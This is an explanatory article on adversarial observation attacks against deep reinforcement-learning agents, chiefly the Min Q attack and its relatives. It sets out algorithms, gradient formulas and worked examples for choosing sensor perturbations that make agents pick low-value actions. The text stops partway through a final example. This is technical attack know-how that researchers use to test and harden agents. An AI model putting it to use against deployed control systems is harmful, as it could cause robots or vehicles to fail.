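# Min Q and Robust Sarsa: observation attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents that minimise action values

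## What is an observation attack on a reinforcement-learning agent?

Min Q and Robust Sarsa are two methods for making a trained reinforcement-learning agent fail. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, such as points in a video game or distance covered by a simulated robot. Both methods change only what the agent observes, by a small amount at each moment, and leave the trained agent and its surroundings unaltered. They choose each change using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the approach behind Min Q, which uses the value function from the agent's own training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement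 Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced Robust Sarsa, which trains a new value function for the attack. Researchers use both methods mainly to test agents, since an agent that withstands a weak attack may still fail under a stronger one.

### States, actions and values

At each time step, the environment is in a state s, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy π is its rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy picks each action a with probability π(a | s). In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy.

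The agent's goal is a high discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Two functions describe how much return to expect:

- The state value V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s if the agent follows its policy.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have picked, and follows its policy from the next step on.

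V is therefore the average of Q over the actions that the policy might pick: V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a).

A hypothetical walking robot has three possible actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A full stride earns a reward of 1 and a short stride earns 0.9. A lunge also earns 1, but it topples the robot and ends the episode. The robot's policy always takes full strides, so V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the full stride has the same Q value. A short stride followed by full ones has a Q value of 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9. The lunge has a Q value of 1.

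Nobody can calculate these values directly for a realistic task, so training algorithms fit a neural network, the critic, to estimate them. The critic an attacker finds in a trained agent depends on the algorithm, and three algorithms are common. A deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate policy. It outputs a Q value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, which works when the list of actions is short. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions such as motor torques. It trains an actor, which outputs the action, and a Q critic, which takes a state and an action and outputs a single Q value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a stochastic actor and a critic that estimates V, which does not compare actions in the same state. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack that needs Q(s, a) cannot use a PPO agent's critic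 without modification.

### A false observation in a true state

Zhang and colleagues also formalised observation attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.) At each step, the environment is in a true state s. The attacker sees s and picks a false observation ŝ = ν(s) from a set B(s) of permitted ones. The victim, the trained agent under attack, observes ŝ and picks an action from its fixed policy π(a | ŝ). The reward and the next state then depend on that action and the true state s.

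In their example, a car plans its route from a GPS reading that is slightly off. The route would be safe from the reported position, but the car is somewhere else, so it hits a wall. The GPS error does not change the car, the wall or the road.

For a fixed victim and a fixed attacker, the value of a state satisfies

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ],

where R is the reward function. The attacker's ν directly alters one term, the policy's input. Other kinds of attack alter other terms. A change to the physics, such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor, alters p, while the agent still observes the true state and can react to it. Tampering with rewards alters R, which can ruin an agent that is still learning but has no effect on the behaviour of a policy that no longer updates. An attack on actions swaps a for something else after the victim has picked it. An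 attacker may in principle act on any part of the process, from the observations to the transition probabilities, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count attacks on observations among the most heavily studied.

An attacker picks whichever reading does the most harm. Ordinary models of noisy sensors do not cover this case because they give each wrong reading a fixed probability.

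If the attacker could show the victim anything at all, the problem would be trivial, so a great deal depends on B(s). Usually it contains every observation whose coordinates all lie within ε of the true ones:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. For Atari video games, Zhang and colleagues set it to 1/255 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they used 0.075 in normalised units. Other papers define the budget differently, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing which rule it belongs to. Pattanaik and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each coordinate. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026)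 also have the attacker falsify the observation and leave the true state unchanged, but they give it a single budget to spread over the whole episode.

A toy problem with three states and two actions, also from Zhang and colleagues, illustrates how much harm false observations can do. The best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 each state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the attacker can show any state in place of any other, it can show the second state when the victim is in the first, and the first state when the victim is in the second or third. The victim then takes the wrong action every time and earns no reward. A policy that flips a coin in every state is worth 50 with or without the attack, because its choices don't depend on what it observes. An attacker can exploit only the differences between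 what a policy does at s and what it does elsewhere in B(s).

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

The tools for finding a harmful ŝ came from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied inputs that a network misclassifies with high confidence after a small, deliberately harmful perturbation. Their explanation starts from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output increases by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. For a given m, this increase grows with n, even though each input moves by only ε.

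The Atari agents in the early attack papers typically take four images of 84 by 84 pixels as input, or 28,224 numbers. Shifting every number in the harmful direction by ε = 0.001 of its range would change a linear output as much as switching about 28 average pixels from one extreme to the other. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the changes it causes mostly cancel out.

Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances many of them come close enough for the same trick to work. The fast gradient sign method takes a loss J, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, computes its gradient with respect to the input x, and makes one step:

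x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

An attacker who wants to lower some quantity, rather than raise it, subtracts the step.

One big step can overshoot when the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ)) ].

Π denotes projection back into the permitted set. With a budget of ε per coordinate, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were similar, so the team conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not find much higher losses. Their evidence comes from the loss of an image classifier, so the conjecture may not hold when an attacker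 follows another function, such as a critic.

Both methods are still commonly used. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark for attacks and defences, includes the one-step method and a version of PGD that takes ten steps of ε/10 by default.

### The attacks of 2017

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use adversarial examples against trained agents at test time. Because an agent has no correct label to move away from, as a classifier does, they assumed that the victim plays well and treated its most probable action as the right answer. They then used the sign-gradient step to make that action less probable. A DQN agent's output changes only when the ranking of its Q values changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For these agents, they turned the Q values into probabilities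 with a softmax, a smooth function that gives higher scores higher probabilities, and used it only to compute the attack.

They tried this on four Atari games and on agents from three training algorithms. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. Perturbations computed on a separately trained agent also lowered the score, but by less. A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness level and is lost in an ordinary 8-bit image, so an attacker would have to add it after the image file is converted to network input. A change of one full brightness level can be stored in an 8-bit image. With ε set to that size and ten steps of PGD, Zhang and colleagues lowered a standard DQN agent's score on Pong from +21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

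These attacks perturb every frame, but most frames of a game don't matter much. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong agent trained with A3C, an algorithm that, like PPO, produces an actor and a V critic. They perturbed a frame only when the victim's own critic estimated its value above a threshold, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. About 120 of these perturbations per episode did much more damage than about 125 applied at every tenth frame. The critic only determined when to attack, and the perturbation itself was still the sign-gradient step away from the preferred action.

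Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed their attack by the victim's preferences. They computed the gap between the probabilities of its most and least preferred actions,

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s),

with a softmax over Q values for DQN agents, and attacked only when the gap reached a threshold. In one of their Pong episodes the gap is small at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, and a perturbation there has no effect on the score. At step 84 the gap is large, and a perturbation makes the paddle go down instead of up and miss the ball. Across five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the time steps removed as much reward as attacking all of them.

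An attacker who has chosen when to attack must still choose which wrong action to make the victim take. Lin and colleagues recognised that any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, whereas success against an agent is measured by how much reward it loses. They steered the victim towards its least preferred action, which for a DQN agent is also the action with the lowest estimated Q. This choice is less reliable for an agent with a policy network, because a probability near zero shows that the agent avoids an action but is little guide to whether the action would lose one point or the whole game.

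The method of Huang and colleagues has no such target. Pattanaik and colleagues objected that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an Atari game in which the best action is to stay put and shoot, and the worst is to stay put without shooting, which can get the agent killed. An attack that only steers the victim away from its best action may produce either the worst action or a fairly harmless one. The paper also describes a small grid world in which the best route and the most damaging route share a move, so an attacker that always disrupts the best action keeps the victim away from the worst outcome.

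An attack that only suppresses the walking robot's preferred action, the full stride, does not distinguish between a short stride and a lunge. But a short stride at every step lowers the robot's return only from 10 to 9, while a single lunge at the start lowers it to 1. The Min Q attack uses the victim's Q network to distinguish between them, by searching for an observation that triggers an action with a low value in the true state.

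## How does the Min Q attack choose a perturbation?

Pattanaik and colleagues, whose attack researchers now call Min Q, define an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action in its current state, meaning the action with the lowest Q value. This definition is only useful if the victim's Q values are roughly right. They assume that a well-trained agent has such values, by analogy with Q-learning on a table of states and actions, where the values converge to the true ones as training time goes to infinity. They acknowledge that there is no such proof for deep networks in general.

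The attacker runs the victim's Q network on both the false observation ŝ and the true state s. The victim will take the action with the highest output at ŝ, and that action's output at s estimates how much it is really worth. The attacker wants an ŝ that makes the victim choose an action that is bad in s.

### The algorithm for discrete actions

The main algorithm attacks a double DQN agent, a variant of DQN designed to curb overestimated Q values. Such an agent keeps a slowly updated copy of its Q network, and the attack uses this copy to score actions, but the logic is the same with a single network. At each time step, the attacker does the following:

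1. Find the worst action in the true state, a_w = argminₐ Q(s, a).
2. Turn the Q values into probabilities with a softmax, π(a | ŝ) = exp Q(ŝ, a) / Σ_b exp Q(ŝ, b).
3. Take the cross-entropy between these probabilities and a target that puts all its weight on a_w. This gives the loss J(ŝ) = −log π(a_w | ŝ), which falls as the worst action becomes more probable. Compute its gradient at ŝ = s.
4. Rescale the gradient to length 1, draw n random step lengths within the budget, and move against the gradient by each of them. This gives n candidate observations.
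5. For each candidate ŝᵢ, find the action it would trigger, aᵢ = argmaxₐ Q(ŝᵢ, a), and look up the value of that action in the true state, Q(s, aᵢ).
6. Show the victim the candidate with the lowest Q(s, aᵢ).

The published pseudocode has two gaps that affect reimplementation. It takes the budget ε as an input but omits it from the step in line 4. It also doesn't specify what to return if no candidate scores below the victim's normal action. The natural fallback is to give the victim the true observation.

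Pattanaik and colleagues also describe two variants. Their "naive" attack doesn't use the gradient. It adds random noise to the true observation n times and applies the same check to the results as in lines 5 and 6. The other variant, which they call stochastic gradient descent, takes n successive steps down the loss and shows the victim the final observation without any check.

### A worked example

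The walking robot's short stride had a Q value of 9.9. If that stride earned no reward, its Q value would be 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the three actions would have these values:

- full stride: 10
- short stride: 9
- lunge: 1

A short stride now costs the victim 1, and a lunge costs 9.

The softmax turns the three values into probabilities of about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00009, so the loss starts at −log π(lunge) ≈ 9.31. The derivative of a cross-entropy loss with respect to each Q output is the action's probability minus its target, which makes the gradient

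∇J = 0.731 ∇Q(ŝ, full) + 0.269 ∇Q(ŝ, short) − 1.000 ∇Q(ŝ, lunge).

A step against this gradient therefore mainly raises the output for the lunge and lowers the output for the full stride. The attack of Huang and colleagues, which makes the preferred action less probable, has very different weights for the same Q values. It lowers the full stride's output and raises the short stride's, both with a weight of 0.269, while the lunge gets a weight of 0.00009. In this example, the older attack pushes almost entirely towards the short stride, which is the less harmful mistake.

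### When the worst action is out of reach

The lunge starts 9 points behind the full stride, and a small budget may not close that gap. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the ideal attacker's choice as any member of the set

{ ŝ ∈ B(s) : argmaxₐ Q(ŝ, a) = argminₐ Q(s, a) },

that is, any permitted observation at which the victim's favourite action is the worst one for the true state. Nothing guarantees that this set has any members.

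Suppose it is empty for the walking robot. The table gives hypothetical outputs of the Q network as the attacker moves further along the gradient direction.

| Step length | Output: full | Output: short | Output: lunge | Softmax probability of lunge | Action the victim takes | Q of that action in the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.00009 | full stride | 10 |
| ε/4 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 | full stride | 10 |
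| ε/2 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 0.002 | short stride | 9 |
| 3ε/4 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 0.013 | full stride | 10 |
| ε | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 0.075 | full stride | 10 |

The loss falls at every step, from 9.31 to 2.59, and the lunge's softmax probability grows more than 800-fold. But at the full budget the victim still takes a full stride and loses nothing. An attacker who followed only the loss would show the victim that last observation. The check on candidates instead picks the observation at ε/2, which makes the victim lose 1.

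An attack without the check can still do a lot of damage. Lütjens and colleagues approximated the ideal attacker with a single sign-gradient step towards the worst action, always using the full budget. They attacked a DQN agent that steered a simulated robot past a pedestrian by choosing among 11 headings, and the attack falsified the pedestrian's position. Collisions rose steeply as the budget grew.

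### What the theorem proves

Pattanaik and colleagues state as a theorem that minimising J yields the optimal attack. In their proof, the target distribution is zero for every action except the worst one, a_w, so J reduces to −log π(a_w | ŝ). Since the logarithm is increasing, the observation that minimises J also maximises the probability of a_w.

This is correct, but it is close to a restatement of the definition. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q value, and a more probable worst action is not necessarily the top one, even when the attacker could have put it there. Take two permitted observations, A and B, with these softmax probabilities:

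- A: full stride 0.46, short stride 0.09, lunge 0.45
- B: full stride 0.30, short stride 0.30, lunge 0.40

The loss is lower at A, so A is the better attack according to the theorem. But the victim takes a full stride at A and lunges at B. With three actions, the agent always picks the worst action if that action's probability is above 1/2, and never picks it if the probability is below 1/3. In between, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two actions.

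The algorithm's check would choose B over A if both were candidates. But every candidate lies on one line through the true state, in the direction of the gradient, and B may not be on that line.

A later version of the proof does not close the gap. *Supplementary for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an appendix to an anonymous conference submission of the same work, generalises the theorem to any measure of divergence between the two distributions, and to a softmax that first divides the Q values by a temperature T. The proof then assumes the minimum divergence is zero, which would require the victim to take the worst action with probability exactly 1. A softmax over finite Q values never outputs exactly 1, and an attacker with a small budget may not be able to bring the probability close to 1.

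The same appendix contains a lemma that does take account of the attacker's limits. In the notation used here, its attacker shows

ŝ = argmin over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Q(s, argmaxₐ Q(ŝ, a)).

This objective applies the check from lines 5 and 6 to every permitted observation instead of n candidates. It is the ideal objective for a greedy agent, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the cross-entropy loss is used as a smooth substitute.

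There are stand-ins that fit a greedy agent better. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, steer greedy victims towards a target action a_t by maximising the margin

π(a_t | ŝ) − max over a ≠ a_t of π(a | ŝ),

which is positive exactly when the victim picks the target. With the lunge as the target, the margin is −0.01 at A and +0.10 at B, so it ranks the two observations correctly. In their attack a separately trained network chooses the target, but the same margin would work with the lowest-valued action.

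### Continuous actions

An agent that outputs motor torques has infinitely many actions, so the attacker can't list them and look up the worst. The usual goal is to minimise the value directly:

ŝ = argmin over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Q(s, π(ŝ)).

Here π(ŝ) is the action that the victim takes when it observes ŝ. Pattanaik and colleagues apply this idea to DDPG agents, whose actor supplies π and critic supplies Q. The random-sampling attack needs no changes. The attacker runs the actor on each noisy observation, uses the critic to compute the value of the resulting action in s, and keeps the observation with the lowest value.

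For the gradient attack, the chain rule splits the effect of the observation into two factors:

∇_ŝ Q(s, π(ŝ)) = (∂π/∂ŝ)ᵀ ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = π(ŝ).

The critic shows which change in the action would lower the value, and the actor shows which change in the observation would produce that change in the action. Take a robot with one motor and two sensor readings. Suppose that each extra unit of torque lowers Q by 4, and that the torque rises by 0.5 per unit of the first reading and falls by 2 per unit of the second. The gradient is then −4 × (0.5, −2) = (−2, 8). To lower the value, the attacker raises the first reading and lowers the second. With a budget of 0.1 on each, the torque goes up by 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 and the estimated value drops by about 1. (The gradient in the 2017 paper has an extra term, an error that Zhang and colleagues later corrected.)

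An attacker can also keep the two stages of the discrete attack, first finding a bad action and then steering the victim towards it. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an attacker who can query the victim's networks but cannot see inside them. Their target is again the action with the lowest Q value. They use the cross-entropy loss for discrete actions and the squared distance between the victim's action and the target for continuous ones. The attacker estimates the gradient by nudging each input number up and down, which takes two queries per number, or 56,448 queries for a typical Atari input. Pan and colleagues reduce the number of queries by sampling only some of the pixels.

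Steering towards a target action has the same weakness for continuous actions as for discrete ones. Suppose a victim normally applies zero torque, which has a value of 10, and the worst torque is +1, which has a value of 1. Within its budget, the attacker can shift the torque by at most 0.5 in either direction. A torque of +0.5 has a value of 9.5, and a torque of −0.5 has a value of 4. Steering towards +1 produces a torque of +0.5 and lowers the value by 0.5, while minimising Q(s, π(ŝ)) over the same observations produces −0.5 and lowers it by 6.

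### The cart-pole and mountain-car experiments

Pattanaik and colleagues compared their attacks on two small control problems. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up. In mountain car, it drives a weak car out of a valley and receives −1 for each step until it reaches the top. Earlier attacks had all targeted agents whose observations were images. Here the observation is four numbers for cart-pole and two for mountain car. The attacked agents used small double DQN networks, one with three layers of 16 units and the other with two layers of 100 units.

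The gradient attack that checks its candidates lowered the reward most in both problems, followed by random sampling. Plain gradient descent and the attack of Huang and colleagues lowered it less. The results are given as curves of reward against perturbation size, without a table of scores, so they show how the attacks rank but not the precise margins between them.

The ranking may be stronger evidence for checking candidates against the Q network than for the new loss, which it is usually taken to support. Plain gradient descent used the same loss as the winning attack and as many steps as the winner had samples, but it did worse than random noise. Only the two stronger attacks tested their candidates against the Q network before choosing one. The comparison with Huang and colleagues changes the loss and adds the check at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. The test was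 also unusually easy for random sampling, because a modest number of samples covers a two-dimensional neighbourhood fairly well. Random sampling would probably do much worse on an Atari screen.

Pattanaik and colleagues ran the same attacks on a second kind of learner, which replaces the deep network with radial basis functions, smooth bumps spread over the state space. This learner estimates Q as a weighted sum of the bumps, and it was more robust to the attacks than the deep network in both problems. They suggest that this is because deep networks with the common ReLU activation are piecewise linear and can be "jerky", so a small change in the observation is enough to change the action, whereas radial basis functions interpolate smoothly.

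That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because the two learners also differed in their training. The radial-basis learner had no memory of past transitions to learn from and no second copy of its network. It also trained for fewer steps than the deep network on cart-pole and for more on mountain car. A fairer test would vary the smoothness of one learner and hold everything else fixed.

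Pattanaik and colleagues published the work in 2018 as a three-page extended abstract at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The abstract contains the same definition, theorem and ranking. They mainly wanted to use the attacks in training, to make agents cope better with changes in physical properties such as mass and friction.

### Where the name "Min Q" comes from

Neither version of the paper calls the attack Min Q. The labels there are "naive sampling" and "gradient based". The name dates from at least 2021, when Sun and colleagues sorted existing attacks into types and gave each a short label. Two of these labels bear on Pattanaik's work:

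- MaxWorst maximises the probability of the action with the lowest Q value. This is the cross-entropy attack on discrete actions.
- MinQ minimises the expected value of the victim's action in the true state, Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a). For a deterministic agent this becomes Q(s, π(ŝ)).

When an agent picks actions at random from its policy, MaxWorst and MinQ can select different observations. Suppose one observation gives the walking robot's three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. With the robot's Q values, the expected values are 9.1 and 8.65. MaxWorst selects the first observation because it makes the lunge more likely, while MinQ selects the second because its expected value is lower.

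Sun and colleagues call MinQ and MaxWorst equivalent when the victim is deterministic. This holds only if some permitted observation triggers the worst action. If none does, the worst action has probability zero everywhere in B(s), so MaxWorst cannot distinguish between observations, while MinQ still ranks a short stride below a full one. The Atari results they report as MinQ come from an implementation that follows Pattanaik's gradient attack with ten iterations, which for a DQN agent presumably means the MaxWorst loss.

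Later papers mostly use the name for the continuous version. *RORL* (2022), which trains agents from a fixed dataset instead of by trial and error, includes a "min Q" attack that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), where Q is averaged over all the agent's critics. The simpler form of the attack tries 50 random observations and keeps the one with the lowest Q, much like Pattanaik's naive attack. The stronger form takes ten gradient steps from each of 20 random observations and keeps the result with the lowest Q. On three simulated robots, attacks that used gradient steps lowered rewards more than attacks that only sampled.

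*Towards Robust Policy* (2024) calls the same objective, argmin Q(s, π(ŝ)), the "Critic Attack". Zhang and colleagues use "Critic" in their tables for a different attack on PPO agents, which have no Q network. That attack shows the agent the observation with the lowest V. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking the formula as well as the name.

Researchers have since adapted the idea. The "Min-OA-Q" attack in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a small disturbance δ to the action instead of the observation, choosing δ to minimise the value of π(s) + δ. Its Q function is trained separately, with the attacker already interfering. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate the false observation from the recent history. The model builds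 the observation by removing noise in stages, and at each stage the value Q(s, π(ŝ)) guides it towards observations that lead to worse actions.

Min Q is used less often to test agents with discrete actions, the setting where it began. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) tests robust DQN agents on Atari with three other attacks: untargeted PGD, an attack that minimises the probability of the best action, and a learned adversary from Sun and colleagues. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports only PGD and the best-action attack when it compares robust DQN agents.

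If no permitted observation can change a greedy agent's action, no observation attack can affect the agent, so leaving Min Q out of an evaluation makes no difference. When the action can change, neither untargeted PGD nor the best-action attack searches for the replacement action with the lowest value.

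## Why can an attack guided by the agent's own critic fail?

An attack that uses the victim's critic can fail because the attacker evaluates the critic at the wrong state, or because the critic is inaccurate. The original gradient for continuous actions used the wrong state, as does the attack that researchers commonly run on PPO agents. The PPO attack sometimes does no more damage than random noise, and it has raised some victims' rewards.

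### The extra term in the gradient

The attacker wants to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent takes when it sees the false observation ŝ. But the gradient that Pattanaik and colleagues gave for DDPG agents is that of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value the action would have if ŝ were the true state. This value is low when ŝ is a bad state, whether or not the action is bad in s.

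With a = π(ŝ), the original gradient has one term more than the corrected one:

- Original: ∇_ŝ Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) = ∇ₛQ(ŝ, a) + (∂π/∂ŝ)ᵀ ∇ₐQ(ŝ, a)
- Corrected: ∇_ŝ Q(s, π(ŝ)) = (∂π/∂ŝ)ᵀ ∇ₐQ(s, a)

The extra term, ∇ₛQ, measures how the value changes with the true state, which the attacker cannot change. At the first step ŝ equals s, so this term is the only difference between the original and corrected formulas. At later steps, the original formula also evaluates ∇ₐQ at the false observation, while the corrected one always uses the true state. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that the corrected formula made the attack more successful.

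A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let the state and the action each be a single number, with

Q(s, a) = 2s − (a − s)² and π(s) = s + 0.1.

The term 2s makes higher states better whatever the victim does, and the squared term penalises any action that differs from s. The victim always overshoots by 0.1. The true state is 1, and the attack budget is ε = 0.1.

| Observation ŝ | Action π(ŝ) | Value if ŝ were true, Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) | Value in the true state, Q(1, π(ŝ)) |
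|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 (no attack) | 1.1 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.19 | 1.96 |

At ŝ = 1, the extra term is 2.2 and the useful term is −0.2, so the original gradient is 2. An attacker who moves against this gradient lowers the observation to 0.9. The imagined state is worse, but the victim's action becomes 1.0, the best possible action in the true state, and its value rises from 1.99 to 2.00. The corrected gradient is −0.2, so an attacker who uses it raises the observation to 1.1. The victim then overshoots the best action by 0.2, and the value falls to 1.96.

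The original algorithm uses the true state to check its candidates, which partly protects the attacker from showing observations that help the victim. In the example, all the candidates lie between 0.9 and 1.0, on the side the gradient points to, and all of them help the victim. The check therefore rejects them all, and the attack does nothing. Random sampling would find the harmful observations above 1 because it tries both sides of the true state. An attacker who follows the original gradient and shows the final observation without a check lacks even the partial protection.

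The extra term weakens the attack most when the victim is well trained. DDPG trains the actor to choose actions with a high Q value under this same critic. Once this training has succeeded, ∇ₐQ is close to zero at the actor's chosen action, unless that action is at the motor's limit. The useful term is then almost zero at the true state, so the original gradient consists almost entirely of the irrelevant term.

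Removing that term stops the attacker from moving in the wrong direction, but the gradient at the starting point can then be close to zero. If the victim in the example didn't overshoot, so that π(s) = s, the corrected gradient at ŝ = 1 would be zero, even though an observation of either 0.9 or 1.1 would lower the value of the victim's action by 0.01. Starting the search from a random point in the perturbation set avoids this problem.

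### The V-based attack on PPO agents

On PPO agents, the usual substitute for Min Q is the V-based critic attack, which shows the agent the observation with the lowest V(ŝ). For a deterministic policy, V(ŝ) equals Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), so the attack minimises the same function as the original DDPG gradient attack. For a stochastic policy, V(ŝ) is the average of Q(ŝ, a) over the victim's actions, so it also evaluates those actions in the perturbed state ŝ instead of the true state s. In the example above, V(ŝ) = 2ŝ − 0.01, so the V-based attack would show an observation of 0.9 and help the victim.

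An attack that follows the gradient of V also lacks the original algorithm's check on candidates, which needs a Q network. Nor does it take the victim's policy into account. The PPO agents of Zhang and colleagues have separate actor and critic networks, so the gradient of V never passes through the actor. The attack may well settle on an observation that leaves the victim's action unchanged.

An attacker can use V correctly by applying it to the next true state s′. If the attacker falsifies a single observation, the victim's value becomes the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), with a drawn from π(a | ŝ) and s′ from p(s′ | s, a). Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) give the equivalent formula for safety costs in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, and point out that it differs from V(ŝ) because the next state follows from the true state, not the false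 one. An attacker with a simulator that can be reset to s could use a PPO critic this way, by simulating the action that the false observation triggers and computing V at the resulting state. Without such a simulator, the attacker needs a Q network. Liu and colleagues train separate Q networks for their attacks and use them to evaluate the victim's actions in the true state.

### When the attack raises the reward

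The V-based attack sometimes works. In the 2020 experiments it cut an ordinary PPO agent's reward on Hopper, the one-legged robot, from 3168 to 1799. This may be because a low-value observation looks like a robot about to fall, so the victim makes a violent correction that destabilises a robot standing upright.

In other cases the V-based attack did little. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared it with random noise of the same size. The attack and the noise were about equally damaging to ordinary PPO agents for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a running robot. The average reward on Walker2d was 3424 under the attack and 3007 under noise, and on HalfCheetah it was 5761 and 5486. These gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes.

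Some victims scored higher under attack than without it. The table shows four of them, and each average is followed by the standard deviation over 50 episodes. The Humanoid result comes from the 2020 paper and the others from the 2021 paper. SA-PPO is a version of PPO that trains the agent to keep its actions steady when its observations change slightly. Humanoid is a simulated human figure and Ant is a four-legged robot.

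| Victim | No attack | V-based critic attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Humanoid | 5271 ± 1074 | 5495 ± 119 | 5648 ± 87 |
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 3705 ± 2 | 3789 ± 15 | 2710 ± 801 |
| SA-PPO, Walker2d | 4487 ± 61 | 4875 ± 30 | 4867 ± 39 |
| SA-PPO, Ant | 4292 ± 384 | 4805 ± 128 | 4986 ± 452 |

The researchers think the attack can fail because it makes the victim more cautious. It shows the victim the worst state in B(s), and the victim takes the action suited to that state. This more conservative action sometimes prevents a fall. They attribute the small improvements under random noise to chance.

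Chance could also explain the Humanoid result under the V-based attack. With 50 episodes, the standard error of the unattacked agent's average is about a seventh of the standard deviation, or roughly 150 points. The rise of 224 points is only about 1.5 times that. The large spread without an attack probably means the agent fell early in a few episodes, which would pull its average down.

The Hopper result is harder to dismiss because the rise, though only 84 points (about 2%), is large compared with the standard error of about 2 points. Random noise made the same agent much worse, so the improvement seems to depend on which observations the attack chose, and caution is a plausible reason. However, the improvement may not be general to SA-PPO on this task. An SA-PPO agent in the 2020 paper had almost the same unattacked reward, 3704, and scored 3698 under the V-based attack.

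On Walker2d and Ant, the rises are also too large to be explained by variation between episodes. But random noise, which isn't biased towards states with low values, produced similar or larger rises. So caution in response to dangerous-looking states is not a good explanation for these two agents. They seem to do better when their observations are slightly wrong in almost any direction, but the averages don't show why.

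### Good value estimates with bad gradients

An attack that relies on the victim's critic can fail even when it uses the true state. Zhang and colleagues point out that the critic may be poorly trained, its output may change sharply when its input changes slightly, or it may have obfuscated gradients, which give the attacker no useful direction. In each case the attacker may push the action the wrong way.

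A critic can have this problem even if its value estimates look excellent. Suppose that the critic in the earlier example has learned

Q̂(s, a) = 2s − (a − s − 0.2)²

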